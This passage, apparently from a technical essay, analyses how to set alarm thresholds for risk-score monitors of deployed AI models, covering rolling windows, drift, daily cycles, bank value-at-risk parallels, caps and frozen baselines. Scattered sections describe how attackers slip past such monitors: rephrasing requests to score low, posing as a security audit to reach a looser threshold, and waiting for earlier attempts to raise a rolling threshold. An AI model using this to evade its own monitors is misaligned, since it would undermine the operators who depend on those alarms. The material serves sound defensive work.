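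The researchers took March 10, 2020, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, as the start of the change. Counting from that day, the monitor missed 27 of 479 windows. When they moved the start 7, 15 and 30 days later, it missed 20, 12 and 0 windows, respectively. Since the window moves forward one day at a time, these counts imply that the first alarm came about 27 days after the declaration, when almost all the data in the window was new. The real change may have begun on a slightly different day, but that probably doesn't explain a lag of nearly a full window.

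Merkow and colleagues also tried windows of 15 and 45 days. Longer windows reacted later but gave a less noisy measure. The researchers suggest that hospitals with fewer scans may need longer windows, which would make their monitoring slower to react.

#### A window that only adjusts the estimate

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor a model's error rate with very few true labels. At each step, the method receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. Another model labels the 15, and the method uses the cases with true labels to correct for that model's mistakes. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the average error since launch exceeds the normal level plus a tolerance.

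The method uses its 60-step window only to decide how much weight to give the second model's labels. In tests on images, shorter windows worked better for abrupt changes and longer ones for gradual changes, though the differences were small. These results would be a misleading guide for a rolling maximum, because a long window hinders detection of a large jump only slightly but hinders detection of a small lasting rise a lot.

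In a test on a question-answering model, harder questions began to arrive at step 200 and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The quality of the second model, which supplies labels, mattered more than the window. The mean time to alarm was 450 steps with the best labeller, GPT-4.1, and 509 with the weakest. Using the window to adjust the weight saved only 11 to 21 steps compared with a fixed weight.

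The average since launch causes a more serious delay, which grows the longer the model has worked well. Suppose the error rate jumps by 0.3 and the tolerance is 0.1. Even with perfect labels, it takes 100 bad steps for the average to reach the tolerance after 200 good steps, and 1,000 after 2,000 good steps. The advantage of this average is that Zhang and colleagues can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, to 25% in their main setting, whereas a rolling maximum keeps raising false alarms at a constant rate.

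#### Conversations that end before the window fills

A long window is useless for monitoring something short. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested CUSUM and four other standard detectors on 100-turn conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B had to track budgets, stocks and similar records. The models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. The size of the drop may differ in stronger models, but the monitors' calculations would work the same way.

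The main version averaged 20 turns and then set aside the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, by which time the collapse was over. The collapse had also affected the conversations meant to show normal behaviour, so in most configurations no threshold for accuracy met the target of 5% false alarms.

Şenol then gave the models a correct summary of the records at each turn, which prevented the collapse and left only the planned increases in difficulty. CUSUM on the 20-turn averages detected these increases in 6 of 18 conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A later version applied CUSUM to the raw values, with turns 1 to 30 as its reference. On simulated data with a drop of 0.3 at turn 31, it raised an alarm by turn 33 in 45% of cases, while the original monitor never did. Averaging before CUSUM adds delay, since CUSUM already accumulates evidence. But the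 raw version, with a threshold set on another model, raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged Llama conversations.

Şenol also derives the smallest drop in accuracy that an average can reliably reveal. If accuracy is p₀ before the change and p₁ after it, and the monitor averages W turns from each of m conversations, the drop must be at least

(z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / √(mW)

where σ² is p(1 − p) for each accuracy, and z₁ and z₂ are constants for the chosen false alarm rate and detection rate. With an initial accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 turns, 5% false alarms and 80% detection, the smallest drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. These figures are for a single check. Allowing for 67 successive checks raises them to 38, 15 and 9 points.

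Since only the product mW matters, 20 turns from each of six conversations are as informative as 120 turns from one, and they arrive much sooner. An operator who wants to detect a fault in the model itself should therefore pool conversations before lengthening the window. Pooling doesn't help detect a fault that affects only one conversation.

Neither remedy helps if the score doesn't respond to the fault. The similarity between a model's repeated answers is commonly used as a sign of reliability. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, so an alarm based on it would not have been useful with any window length.

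### Weighing reviews against delay

The alarm budget gives a shortest window and the required delay a longest one. Between them, the operator can choose by cost. The software company SAS lists this approach, economic design, as one of three main ways to set up a CUSUM, and it works equally well for a rolling maximum. Let c be the cost of reviewing one false alarm, v the number of real incidents per day, L the loss from each affected unit until the alarm, and W(n) the mean wait. The daily cost is then

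c × N/(n + 1) + v × L × W(n)

Suppose a service runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and each review costs $20. Once every 30 days, somebody takes over an agent. That agent's tasks then score two standard deviations higher and cost $500 each until the first alarm stops them.

| Window length | False alarms a day | Cost of reviews | Cost of delay | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | $1,980 | $45 | $2,025 |
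| 1,000 | 10 | $200 | $121 | $321 |
| 2,000 | 5 | $100 | $169 | $269 |
| 5,000 | 2 | $40 | $270 | $310 |
| 10,000 | 1 | $20 | $389 | $409 |

The cost is lowest with a window slightly longer than 2,000 scores, but any window between 1,500 and 3,000 scores keeps it within about 5% of the minimum. Even at the best setting, reviewers see about 150 false alarms for every real incident, and the calculation assumes that they still examine every alarm properly.

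It also assumes that the loss grows steadily with each task. If a single task can do irreversible damage, the operator should look at the chance of catching the first one. That chance is about 10% with a window of 2,000 and 37% with a window of 100, so neither window is good enough to be the only safeguard.

Operators are usually least certain about how far a real incident raises the scores. If the rise were one standard deviation instead of two, the best window would be about 500 scores, and if it were three, about 9,000. A window that is too long costs more than one that is too short. With a window of 2,000, a rise of one standard deviation costs the operator about $1,620 a day, compared with $950 for the best window. A rise of three costs $143 a day, compared with about $90. An operator who can't estimate the rise from simulated attacks should therefore choose a window towards the short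 end of what the reviewers can handle.

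## How drift and autocorrelation mislead a rolling threshold

The calculations so far assume that the distribution of harmless scores stays the same. In practice, users come and go, developers update models, and attackers change their methods. When such a change affects much of the traffic, the new scores soon fill the window and the threshold moves to their level. A rolling maximum therefore raises extra alarms while scores are rising and returns to its usual alarm rate once they level off, no matter how high they are.

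### A permanent jump

Suppose that from some unit on, every new score is higher than every old one, and that the new scores are exchangeable among themselves. The first new score is certain to raise an alarm. The second raises one only if it exceeds the first, which has probability one half, and the third only if it is the highest of three. In general, the j-th score after the jump raises an alarm with probability 1/j until the window holds only new scores. The expected number of alarms in the first n scores is

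1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum is the n-th *harmonic number*, which is close to ln n + 0.577, or about 7.5 for a window of 1,000. The table compares these alarms with those of a threshold frozen at the maximum of a thousand scores from before the jump.

| Scores after the jump | Rolling maximum | Rolling maximum, no jump | Frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.9 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 11 to 100 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 90 |
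| 101 to 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 900 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

After the first thousand scores, the rolling maximum raises chance alarms only at its usual rate, even though every unit now scores higher than anything the service produced before.

The mathematics comes from the study of *records*, values that exceed all earlier ones, such as the hottest day since measurements began. Godrèche and Luck (2019), in *Records for the moving average of a time series*, derive the probability 1/j from exchangeability alone. They add that when scores are independent, whether one is a record doesn't affect whether another is. The count, which averages 7.5, therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.4.

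Such a burst is easy to overlook. The earlier service, with a million units a day and n = 999, already gets about 1,000 false alarms daily, give or take 20. The jump adds 6.5 alarms to that total, all within the first 86 seconds. An operator will miss it in the daily totals but might notice it in the timing of the alarms. With the 199,999-score window from the previous section, the jump causes about 12.8 alarms in 4.8 hours, when the usual number is one. The longer window makes the burst easier to see, but its alarm rate also returns to the usual five a day.

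Setting the threshold at a lower-ranked score lengthens the burst of alarms. If the threshold is the k-th highest score, the first k scores after the jump all raise alarms, and each later score, the j-th after the jump, raises one with probability k/j. With the tenth-highest of 9,999 scores as the threshold, this gives about 79 alarms in the next 9,999 scores, instead of the ten expected without a jump.

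The harmonic sum also applies to a monitor that starts with an empty window and compares each new score with those collected so far. The first thousand scores raise about 7.5 alarms on average, counting the first score as an alarm. An operator who clears the window after replacing the judge will therefore see the same pattern of alarms as after a permanent jump in risk.

A drop in scores has the opposite effect. If a new judge scores everything lower than the old one did, no unit can raise an alarm until the last of the old scores has left the window. Until then, the alarm log looks the same as it would in a quiet period.

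### A slow rise

Risk can also rise gradually, by an amount d with each new score. The alarm rate then depends on the shape of the distribution, and for most shapes it has no simple formula. The *Gumbel distribution*, one of the limiting distributions in extreme value theory, is an exception. It has a single peak and a right tail that decays exponentially. Its scale b, a measure of spread, is about 0.78 standard deviations.

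For independent Gumbel scores with the same scale, the chance that a particular one is the highest is proportional to e^(m/b), where m is the centre of its distribution. Give the newest score a weight of 1. The score before it has a centre lower by d, so its weight is e^(−d/b), and the one i places back has a weight of e^(−id/b). Dividing the newest score's weight by the sum of all n + 1 weights gives the alarm rate:

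(1 − e^(−d/b)) / (1 − e^(−(n+1)d/b))

*Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012), a review of this field, prints the formula with n in place of n + 1. With n past scores, using n would give a rate of 1/n without drift instead of the correct 1/(n + 1).

If n = 1,000 and d/b = 0.001, scores rise by one scale unit over the length of a window, and the alarm rate is 0.16%, compared with 0.10% for stable scores. A frozen threshold makes the rise much easier to detect. If 0.1% of scores exceeded it before the rise, about 14% of new scores exceed it after 5,000 more.

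Over those 5,000 scores, the frozen threshold raises about 142 alarms and the rolling maximum raises about eight. Without drift, the rolling maximum would raise five on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so eight alarms are weak evidence of drift at best.

The extra alarms depend mainly on how far scores rise within one window. If they rise by x scale units, the alarm rate is higher by a factor of about

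x / (1 − e^(−x))

The factor is 1.05 for x = 0.1, 1.58 for x = 1 and 10 for x = 10. A longer window therefore makes a given drift more visible, because new scores are compared with older, lower ones. With d/b = 0.001 and a window of 10,000, the alarm rate is 0.10% instead of the 0.01% expected without drift, but scores have risen by ten scale units before the full effect appears. According to *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010), the chance of a new record under a steady trend falls at first and then settles at a constant above zero if the scores have a finite mean. Once it has settled, a longer window no longer reduces the number of alarms.

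At a busy service, realistic drift is much slower. Suppose scores at the million-unit service, with its 4.8-hour window, rise by one scale unit a week. They rise by only 0.03 units within a window, so the rolling maximum gives 5.07 alarms a day instead of 5. A threshold frozen before the rise would give about 14 alarms a day after one week and 273 after four.

The same weights apply to a smaller jump than the one in the table. If Gumbel scores suddenly rise by three scale units and n = 1,000, the first new score has only a 2% chance of raising an alarm under the rolling threshold, and the next thousand raise about three alarms. The frozen threshold raises about 20 alarms per thousand scores for as long as the scores stay high.

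#### How the tail changes the result

The effect of drift on the alarm rate depends on the distribution of scores. For normal scores, Wergen's approximation implies that a rise of 0.1 standard deviations per window of 1,000 increases the alarm rate by about 16%. For Gumbel scores with the same standard deviation, the increase is 6.5%. If the distribution has heavy tails, the effect shrinks as the window grows, because one old extreme value can stay above many slowly rising new ones. The effect tends to grow with the window if scores have a hard upper limit.

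Alarms from a slow rise in scores can also look as evenly scattered as alarms from chance, so an operator can't expect a trend to show up as clusters of alarms. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011) found that under a steady trend, records from a Gumbel distribution occur independently of each other. For normally distributed scores, Wergen reports that one record even makes another immediately after it less likely.

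These results assume a steady rise on the scale where the scores have the stated distribution. That scale need not be the one the monitor reports, because a rolling maximum uses only the order of the scores. For example, the Gumbel formula also holds for probabilities if their log-odds have a Gumbel distribution and rise steadily.

### A score that wanders

Some scores have no stable level to return to. For example, a daily failure rate may depend on upstream data that change a little every day, so each day's rate is close to the previous day's. The extreme case is a *random walk*, in which each value equals the previous value plus an independent random step. A step up is as likely as a step down of the same size.

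The newest value of a random walk is the highest of the last n + 1 if the walk, read backwards from the present, never rises above its starting point. With one earlier value the probability is 1/2, with two it is 3/8 and with three 5/16. For large n it is close to

1 / √(πn)

At n = 1,000 this is about 1.8%, roughly 18 times the textbook rate of one in 1,001. Majumdar and Ziff (2008), in *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, proved that the result holds for any continuous, symmetric distribution of steps, even one so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite.

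Lengthening the window, the usual remedy for too many alarms, works poorly here because the alarm rate falls only with the square root of the window's length. Cutting alarms to a tenth therefore requires a window a hundred times as long, and a rate of one alarm per thousand scores requires a window of about 318,000 scores.

The alarms also come in runs. After an alarm, the latest value is the highest in the window, so the next value raises another alarm whenever the walk steps up, which it does half the time. For stable scores and n = 1,000, that chance would be about one in a thousand. Five alarms in a row are ordinary for a random walk, but someone who sees them may conclude that an attack is under way.

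A real upward trend is hard to detect in a random walk. Suppose each step includes an upward drift of 0.001 times the standard deviation of a step. By Wergen's formula for a walk with slight drift, this raises the alarm rate at n = 1,000 from 1.78% to 1.85%. Over 1,000 steps, the drift adds up to one such standard deviation, while the random steps typically move the walk about 32 standard deviations up or down.

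The scores of individual replies probably vary independently around an average that wanders slowly. They rarely behave like a pure random walk, because replies differ a lot from one another even when the average is steady. If the average moves by 1% of the variation between replies per score, it typically wanders by about a third of that variation over 1,000 scores, but by more than three times that variation over 100,000. The textbook rate can therefore be a fair approximation for a window of 1,000 scores but badly wrong for one of 100,000.

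### Clusters and daily cycles

Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring scores to be alike, can also distort the alarm rate even when the long-run distribution of scores never changes. Suppose that users send ten requests in a row, and that they differ so much that the highest-scoring user's requests all outscore everyone else's. A window of 1,000 requests then covers about 100 users, and a new user outscores all of them about 1% of the time. Such a user's first request raises an alarm, the second does so with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3 and so on, as after a permanent jump. The ten requests raise 2.9 alarms on average. The overall alarm rate is therefore 0.29%, instead of the 0.10% expected with independent scores, and the alarms arrive in short bursts from very few users.

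Because of these bursts, an operator should count affected users or episodes as well as alarms. In this example, about ten users in a thousand trigger about 29 alarms between them. If the scores were independent, about ten users would still trigger alarms, but only about one each.

Averaging successive scores creates autocorrelation too. Godrèche and Luck studied the records of a moving average of p independent values. If the tail of the values' distribution decays faster than an exponential, averaging doesn't change the long-run record rate. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the long-run rate is 3/2 times as high for p = 2, 15/8 times for p = 3 and 35/16 times for p = 4, because one enormous value enters p successive averages. The first of these averages breaks the record, and the second breaks it again half the time, when the value it adds is larger than the one it drops.

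Continuing Godrèche and Luck's series to p = 7 gives a factor of about 2.9. An operator who replaces heavy-tailed daily failure rates with their weekly average, and still expects one false alarm per n + 1 values, may get almost three. They derive these factors for very long histories, and the effect can differ at ordinary window lengths. For values with an exponential tail, for example, the excess from averaging in pairs eventually vanishes, but it shrinks only as 1/ln n and is still about 14% at n = 1,000.

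A daily cycle acts like a jump in scores that later reverses. Suppose a service handles 10,000 units a day, half in the daytime and half in the evening, and every evening score exceeds every daytime score because people ask about different things. With a window of 1,000, the first thousand evening units raise 7.5 alarms on average, and the remaining 4,000 raise about four by chance. The threshold is still at the evening level each morning, so the first thousand daytime units predictably raise no alarm. The other 4,000 raise about four. The total is 15.5 alarms a day, compared with the ten expected without a cycle.

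A window of 10,000 scores covers exactly one day and gives the correct total of one false alarm a day, but all of these alarms come in the evening. During the day the threshold is far too high, because an attack has to score above all of the previous evening's traffic to raise an alarm.

### The record of value at risk

Banks have for decades used a rolling quantile to compute *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a given share of days, often 1%. In this method, called *historical simulation*, the bank calculates what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each recent trading day and picks a high quantile of those losses. A day with a larger actual loss is called an *exception* and corresponds to an alarm.

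*The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, Federal Reserve, 2001) examines this method. With a 250-day window, the 1% value at risk is the third-largest loss. If losses were exchangeable, the next day's loss would exceed it with probability 3/251, or about 1.2%.

The stock market crash of October 19, 1987 hardly changed the next day's risk estimate for a portfolio of American shares. The estimate was the third-largest loss in the window. The crash became the largest, so the previous second-largest became the third-largest, and it happened to be close to the loss it replaced. At the 5% level, losses exceeded the estimate on 7 of the 21 trading days that month, when about one was expected.

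Pritsker also calculated how often the estimate should rise. He assumed a GARCH model, in which a large price movement in either direction makes further large movements more likely. If volatility starts at its average, risk increases after any movement of more than one standard deviation, which happens on about 32% of days. The historical simulation estimate can rise only after a loss that exceeds it, which happens on about 1% of days. A rolling maximum has the same limitation, because changes among the lower scores cannot raise it.

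To measure the errors, Pritsker fitted GARCH models to the daily exchange rates of ten currencies against the dollar from 1973 to 1997. He simulated 200 years of daily returns for each currency except the Italian lira, whose fitted model was unstable. Because the data were artificial, he knew the true value at risk each day. The typical error was about 25% of the true value. In a two-year stretch of the simulated British pound, historical simulation understated risk by 40% to 100% for a fifth of a year.

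Standard checks barely detected the errors in the risk estimates. Losses exceeded the estimates 1.5% of the time, close to the 1% target and closer to the 1.2% expected from ranks alone. The errors lasted for months. For historical simulation at the 1% level, errors 50 days apart still had a correlation of about 0.5. But exceptions, the days when losses exceeded the estimate, had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.03 with exceptions on the following days, because most days with a badly understated risk still pass without an exception. Pritsker estimated that it would take 37 years of daily data to detect correlations of 0.015, which he found for a version that gives recent days more weight. A correct average alarm rate is therefore poor evidence that a rolling threshold is right at any particular time.

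Giving recent days more weight solved only part of the problem. After the 1987 crash, the weighted method immediately raised the estimated risk of owning shares. For an investor who had bet on falling prices, the crash was a large gain, so the estimate did not change until the market partly recovered and the investor lost money.

Real banks had the same problem in the financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined five large American banks, three of which used standard historical simulation. For four of the five, the share of exceptions over the whole period was not significantly different from 1%. Yet nearly all the exceptions came after the crisis began in June 2007, and for every bank, tests rejected independence of the exceptions. GARCH-based estimates still produced too many exceptions in the crisis, but fewer than the banks'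 own estimates did, and those exceptions did not cluster.

Slow adjustment only partly explains why there were few exceptions before 2007. The banks' reported revenues also included fees and interest, which offset trading losses. In a later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found that the estimates were also too cautious after the crisis, as one would expect from windows that still contained crisis losses.

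The pandemic produced a similar sequence. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Anderson and Mawhirter, 2023) reports that exceptions in the past ten business days helped predict further ones, and more so during the crisis. A trade press article, *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, reports that about three dozen American banks had at most seven exceptions combined in any quarter from spring 2020 to autumn 2021. At a true rate of 1%, they should have had about 23 per quarter. The quarterly count then rose to between 10 and 30. Losses from March 2020 may have kept the value-at-risk estimates high until they dropped out of the rolling windows, though calmer markets could also explain part of the low counts.

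The comparison with AI monitoring is limited because a bank's loss is a harm that has definitely happened, measured in money, while a risk score is only a monitor's estimate that something harmful is happening.

### Harmless drift and a real rise in risk

Scores can rise for harmless reasons. A new group of users, such as security researchers, may ask legitimate questions that look suspicious. A provider may replace the model behind the judge, as Nesen and colleagues warn. Scores can also rise because more people are attempting attacks or because an agent has begun to behave worse. Each cause calls for a different response, even though the scores can be the same.

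Suppose that 0.1% of a service's units are attacks, and that 90% of attacks and 0.91% of harmless units score above 0.9. About 1% of all units then score above 0.9. One month this share doubles to 2%, and two explanations fit the new figure equally well. The share of harmless units scoring above 0.9 may have risen from 0.91% to 1.91%, with no change in attacks. Or attacks may have grown twelvefold, from 0.1% to 1.2% of traffic, with no change in how harmless units score.

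Looking at the whole distribution of scores does not remove the ambiguity. The distribution mixes harmless and harmful units, so it can change when either group changes or when their proportions do. A test that uses only scores gives the same result for different causes if they produce the same scores. A sudden jump at the moment of a software update makes a harmless cause more plausible, but that judgement relies on the update's date, which is not in the scores.

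Bank regulators faced this problem in March 2020. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceptions at nine of the largest American banks in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 each. A correct 1% estimate would have produced about 0.6 per bank. Under the usual rule, many exceptions indicate a poor risk model, and the banks' capital requirements would have risen by $3.3 billion. Alternatively, the models were reasonable and the markets had become far more dangerous.

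The count of exceptions could not show what caused them, so Abboud and colleagues used other evidence. They collected data on losses and market movements from 25 banks and found that daily movements were almost always larger than in the 2008 crisis. They also tested simple risk models on a portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Historical simulation had nine exceptions in the quarter, and the best GARCH models had six, about as many as the banks' own models. They concluded that unusual markets were the main cause, but acknowledge that banks tend to overstate value at risk, which may have made the banks' models look better than they were. The regulators left the exceptions from March 6 to March 27 out of the calculation.

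When risk scores rise, the operator of an AI system needs outside evidence to tell whether the monitor or the traffic has changed. This evidence could be human labels for a random sample of recent units, or a set of stored texts that both the old and the new judge score. If the new judge gives the stored texts higher scores, the monitor has changed. If it gives them the same scores, the traffic has changed, and only the human labels can show whether it has become more dangerous.

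Risk can also rise while scores stay flat or fall, for instance when attackers learn to phrase requests so that the monitor rates them as harmless. In that case, neither a rolling nor a frozen threshold raises more alarms, and labeling a sample of only high-scoring units would miss the change too.

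## Thresholds that still alarm when risk rises slowly

A rolling maximum adapts to a slow rise because it compares each score only with recent traffic. To prevent this, an operator has to tie the threshold to something that recent traffic can't change, such as a fixed limit, a reviewer's decision, an older set of scores or a sample of labelled cases. These additions cause false alarms or require labour or data, so it makes sense to start with the one that adds the least burden.

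### A fixed cap

The cheapest addition is a constant limit C. The threshold becomes the lower of two values,

min{ M(t), C }

so any score above C raises an alarm, however high recent scores have been. A sensible C is the lowest score at which the operator would always want a person to look, judging from simulated attacks or past incidents.

If a share c of harmless scores lies above the cap, and scores are independent, the false alarm rate is

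c + (1 − c)^(n+1) / (n + 1)

The first term counts scores above the cap, and the second counts scores below the cap that exceed the rolling maximum. For the service with a million units a day and a window of 199,999 scores, the cap raises the daily total from 5 false alarms to 5.1 if one harmless score in a million exceeds it, and to 100 if one in 10,000 does. The cap adds very few false alarms as long as it lies above the usual rolling maximum.

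In the earlier example of a slow rise, scores at this service climbed by one scale unit a week, and the rolling maximum still gave about five alarms a day. With the one-in-a-million cap, there are 5.7 alarms a day after one week, 8.5 after two, 20 after three and 55 after four, so the operator notices the rise in the third or fourth week.

The cap is of little use while scores are rising but still below it. It is also tied to one monitor's scale, so a new judge can make it far too strict or too loose.

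### Holding alarming scores for review

The second addition keeps each score that triggers an alarm out of the window until a person has reviewed the unit. Scores from confirmed attacks stay out, and harmless scores return to the positions they would have had. A rolling threshold can then rise only through scores that a reviewer has approved.

If no score ever returns, the threshold can only fall, as noted earlier, and it falls quickly. Whenever the highest score leaves the window, the threshold drops to the next highest, which adds about 1/n to the false alarm rate. This happens roughly twice per window length, because the highest score is on average halfway through the window. After w windows of accepted scores, the false alarm rate is about

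(2w + 2/3) / n

while it remains small. With n = 999, it rises from 0.1% to about 0.3% after one window and 2% after ten. After a hundred windows, which take the million-unit service less than three hours, about 18% of harmless units raise an alarm.

Slow reviews have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose D new scores arrive during a review, and all harmless scores return to the window afterwards. A score that causes a false alarm must exceed at least the n − D older scores whose reviews are complete, so the false alarm rate is at most 1/(n − D + 1). With a window of 199,999 scores and reviews that take an hour, the million-unit service gets at most 6.3 false alarms a day instead of 5. A window of 999 scores lasts only 86 seconds in that service, which is too short for any human review.

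Automatically releasing unreviewed scores after a day keeps the false alarm rate down, but an attacker then only has to wait until their earlier attempts have raised the threshold.

If a harmless jump puts every new score above the old maximum, every unit raises an alarm and waits for review, and the window stops moving. The operator then has to restart the calibration.

Reviewers can also miss a gradual rise in risk because they judge one unit at a time. If each unit that triggers an alarm is only slightly more worrying than the last one they approved, they may approve them all.

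### Comparing recent scores with older ones

To see a gradual rise, the operator can compare a short recent window with a longer or frozen one. Target's shopping monitor, which Nesen and colleagues describe, does this with both the judge's mean relevance score and the share of recommendations at or below the cut-off. It makes two comparisons for each recommendation strategy:

| Check | Warning | Critical alert |
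|---|---|---|
| Current run against the past 7 days | Mean 1.5 points lower, or flagged share 15 percentage points higher | 2.5 points, or 25 percentage points |
| Past 7 days against the past 30 days | Mean 1.0 point lower, or flagged share 10 percentage points higher | 2.0 points, or 20 percentage points |

The first check is for abrupt changes and the second is for gradual ones. A mean that rises by 2.0 points also triggers an alert, because a sudden improvement is more likely to come from a data fault than from better recommendations. The gradual check starts about a week after deployment, when the longer window first contains records that the shorter one does not.

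A steady rise in the flagged share can escape both checks if it is slow enough. During such a rise, the seven-day average reflects the share 3.5 days ago and the 30-day average reflects the share 15 days ago, so the gap between them equals 11.5 days of increase. At 0.7 percentage points a day, the gap settles at about 8 points, below the 10 needed for a warning, and a single run is only about 2.5 points above the seven-day average. The flagged share could therefore rise from 28% to 49% in a month without a warning. If the current seven-day average were instead compared with one frozen before the rise, the same 10-point limit would give a warning on day 18.

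Both of Target's baselines also adapt to a permanent jump. If the flagged share suddenly rises by 20 points and stays there, the abrupt check fires for almost two days. The gradual check fires from about day 5 to day 15, and neither fires after that. An operator should therefore keep a warning open until someone has found the cause, even if the check has stopped firing.

Comparing risk scores with a frozen baseline works well because it can use the many moderately high scores as well as the few extreme ones. Suppose the operator stores 100,000 scores from a period judged normal and notes the 1,000th highest. If risk has not changed, about 1% of later scores should exceed that level, so a random sample of 10,000 scores from the past day should contain about 100 that do. The standard deviation of that count is about 10.5 if scores are independent. A warning set four standard deviations higher,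 at 142, would detect the rise of one scale unit a week in about three days. If high scores cluster, the count varies more and the limit needs to be higher.

A frozen reference needs maintenance because it will eventually describe users and products that no longer exist, and because harmless drift triggers alarms as readily as real danger does. Replacing it on a fixed schedule without checking any labels would turn it into a rolling window that updates slowly.

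### Letting the threshold depend on context

Harmless scores often vary predictably, so a single threshold is too high in some situations and too low in others. In the earlier example, every evening score exceeded every daytime score, so a daytime attack could go unnoticed unless it outscored the previous evening's traffic. With a separate window of 1,000 scores for each half of the day, a service that handles 5,000 units in each half gets about five false alarms per half, and a daytime attack has to outscore only daytime traffic to raise an alarm.

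Steland (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification*, gives a general formula. Let z be the context, π(z) the share of units that should raise an alarm in that context, and Ψ the distribution function of the standardised scores. The threshold, in standard deviations above the mean, is

c(z) = Ψ⁻¹(1 − π(z))

The overall alarm rate is the average of π(z) over all traffic, so the operator can make the monitor more sensitive in one context and less sensitive in another without changing the overall rate.

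Suppose 10% of an agent's tasks involve payments, and the operator accepts an overall false alarm rate of 0.1%. The operator could allow a rate of 0.55% on payment tasks and 0.05% on the rest. If harmless scores follow the same normal distribution everywhere and an attack raises them by three standard deviations, the monitor catches 68% of attacks on payment tasks and 39% on other tasks, compared with 46% on both if every task had the same 0.1% rate.

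The formula assumes that scores have the same distribution in every context. If they don't, as with the evening scores, each context needs its own Ψ. Steland estimates π(z) from labelled past cases in similar contexts, and warns that any bias in those labels passes into the rule. If reviewers rarely looked at night-time traffic, they would have recorded few incidents then, and the night-time threshold would be too high. Steland's main test used credit data, with a credit-score threshold that depended on the size of the loan. The rule classified 72.2% of new cases correctly, nearly as many as more complex models did, but the test didn't measure how the method performs on a stream whose risk is rising.

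The stage of a task can serve as context too. *ReAP* sets thresholds for detecting robot failures this way because scores can change from one phase to the next even in successful runs. It tries lining up the runs by time step, by the fraction of the run completed, and by a fixed number of stages. For each, it either takes a separate quantile at every point or draws a band meant to contain the whole score curve of a successful run. The band is safer for long tasks because separate quantiles add another chance of a false alarm at every point.

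Across four simulated settings, the complete monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.80, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. The first alarm came on average 40% of the way through failed runs, counting missed failures as 100%. These figures don't measure how much the varying thresholds contributed to the monitor's performance. An AI agent's runs also have no fixed length, so it is hard to tell when the agent is halfway through one.

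Setting a separate threshold for each context leaves less data for each one. An operator with 200 agent tasks a day fills a window of 1,399 scores in a week, but would need 24 weeks to fill a window of that size for each hour of the day. Attackers may also be able to choose their context, for example by presenting an attack as a security audit if audits have a higher threshold. If risk rises in only one context, that context's rolling window still adapts to the rise, so each context still needs a cap or a frozen reference.

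### Restarting after a change of model or monitor

When the model, the judge or the judge's instructions change, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones, so the operator should start a new window and set a new cap and a new frozen reference.

If only the monitor has changed, the operator can fill the new window before the switch by scoring stored conversations with the new monitor. If the monitored model has changed, its replies have changed, so the operator has to run the new model on stored prompts and score its replies.

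Target's system stores the judge's identity with every run, but that record can't reveal a silent replacement. Nesen and colleagues intend their drift checks to complement regular re-scoring of a fixed set of examples. Re-scoring can reveal a changed judge even when the scores of live traffic look the same.

Restarting the monitor is risky when the new reference contains attacks. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, studied this with a system that adds small probes to a safety classifier to estimate whether each of its verdicts is wrong. When the monitor detects drift, the operator labels a sample of traffic and updates the probes. The monitor then restarts with a reference that includes the new attack at the share of traffic it had reached when the alarm went off. This is reasonable if the updated system handles the attack, but it makes later attacks stand out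 less.

Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences in which one attack campaign followed another. The system completed twelve repairs across the five sequences. In the longest sequence, attacks eventually made up more than half of the reference. Two sequences ended with a campaign that never raised an alarm, one involving material harm and the other fraud. These were the fourth and fifth campaigns in their sequences. Because only an alarm led to labelling, an operator would have had no labels to show whether the missed campaigns did damage.

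An operator can reduce this risk by building the new reference only from traffic that people have reviewed, and by continuing to score an old, clean reference set with each new monitor. Requiring a recorded change of model or monitor before any restart also helps, because restarting whenever alarms become frequent is in effect a return to a rolling threshold.

### Tracking a target alarm rate

A different approach drops the window and adjusts the threshold after every score. Let q(t) be the threshold, a the target alarm rate and h a step size. The update is

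q(t + 1) = q(t) + h × (1[alarm at t] − a)

where 1[alarm at t] is 1 if the unit raised an alarm and 0 if it did not. With a = 0.001, h = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.80, a unit without an alarm lowers the threshold by 0.00005. An alarm raises it by 0.04995, to about 0.85, and 999 units without an alarm bring it back to 0.80.

Timans, Verma and colleagues describe a version for general losses in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) and trace it to Gibbs and Candès's 2021 work on prediction sets. Conformal PID control, a 2023 method, updates the threshold directly and adds terms that respond to accumulated errors and to forecasts of the next score.

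The appeal is a guarantee that holds for any sequence of scores, even one chosen by an attacker. Adding up the updates over T units gives

number of alarms − aT = (q(T + 1) − q(1)) / h

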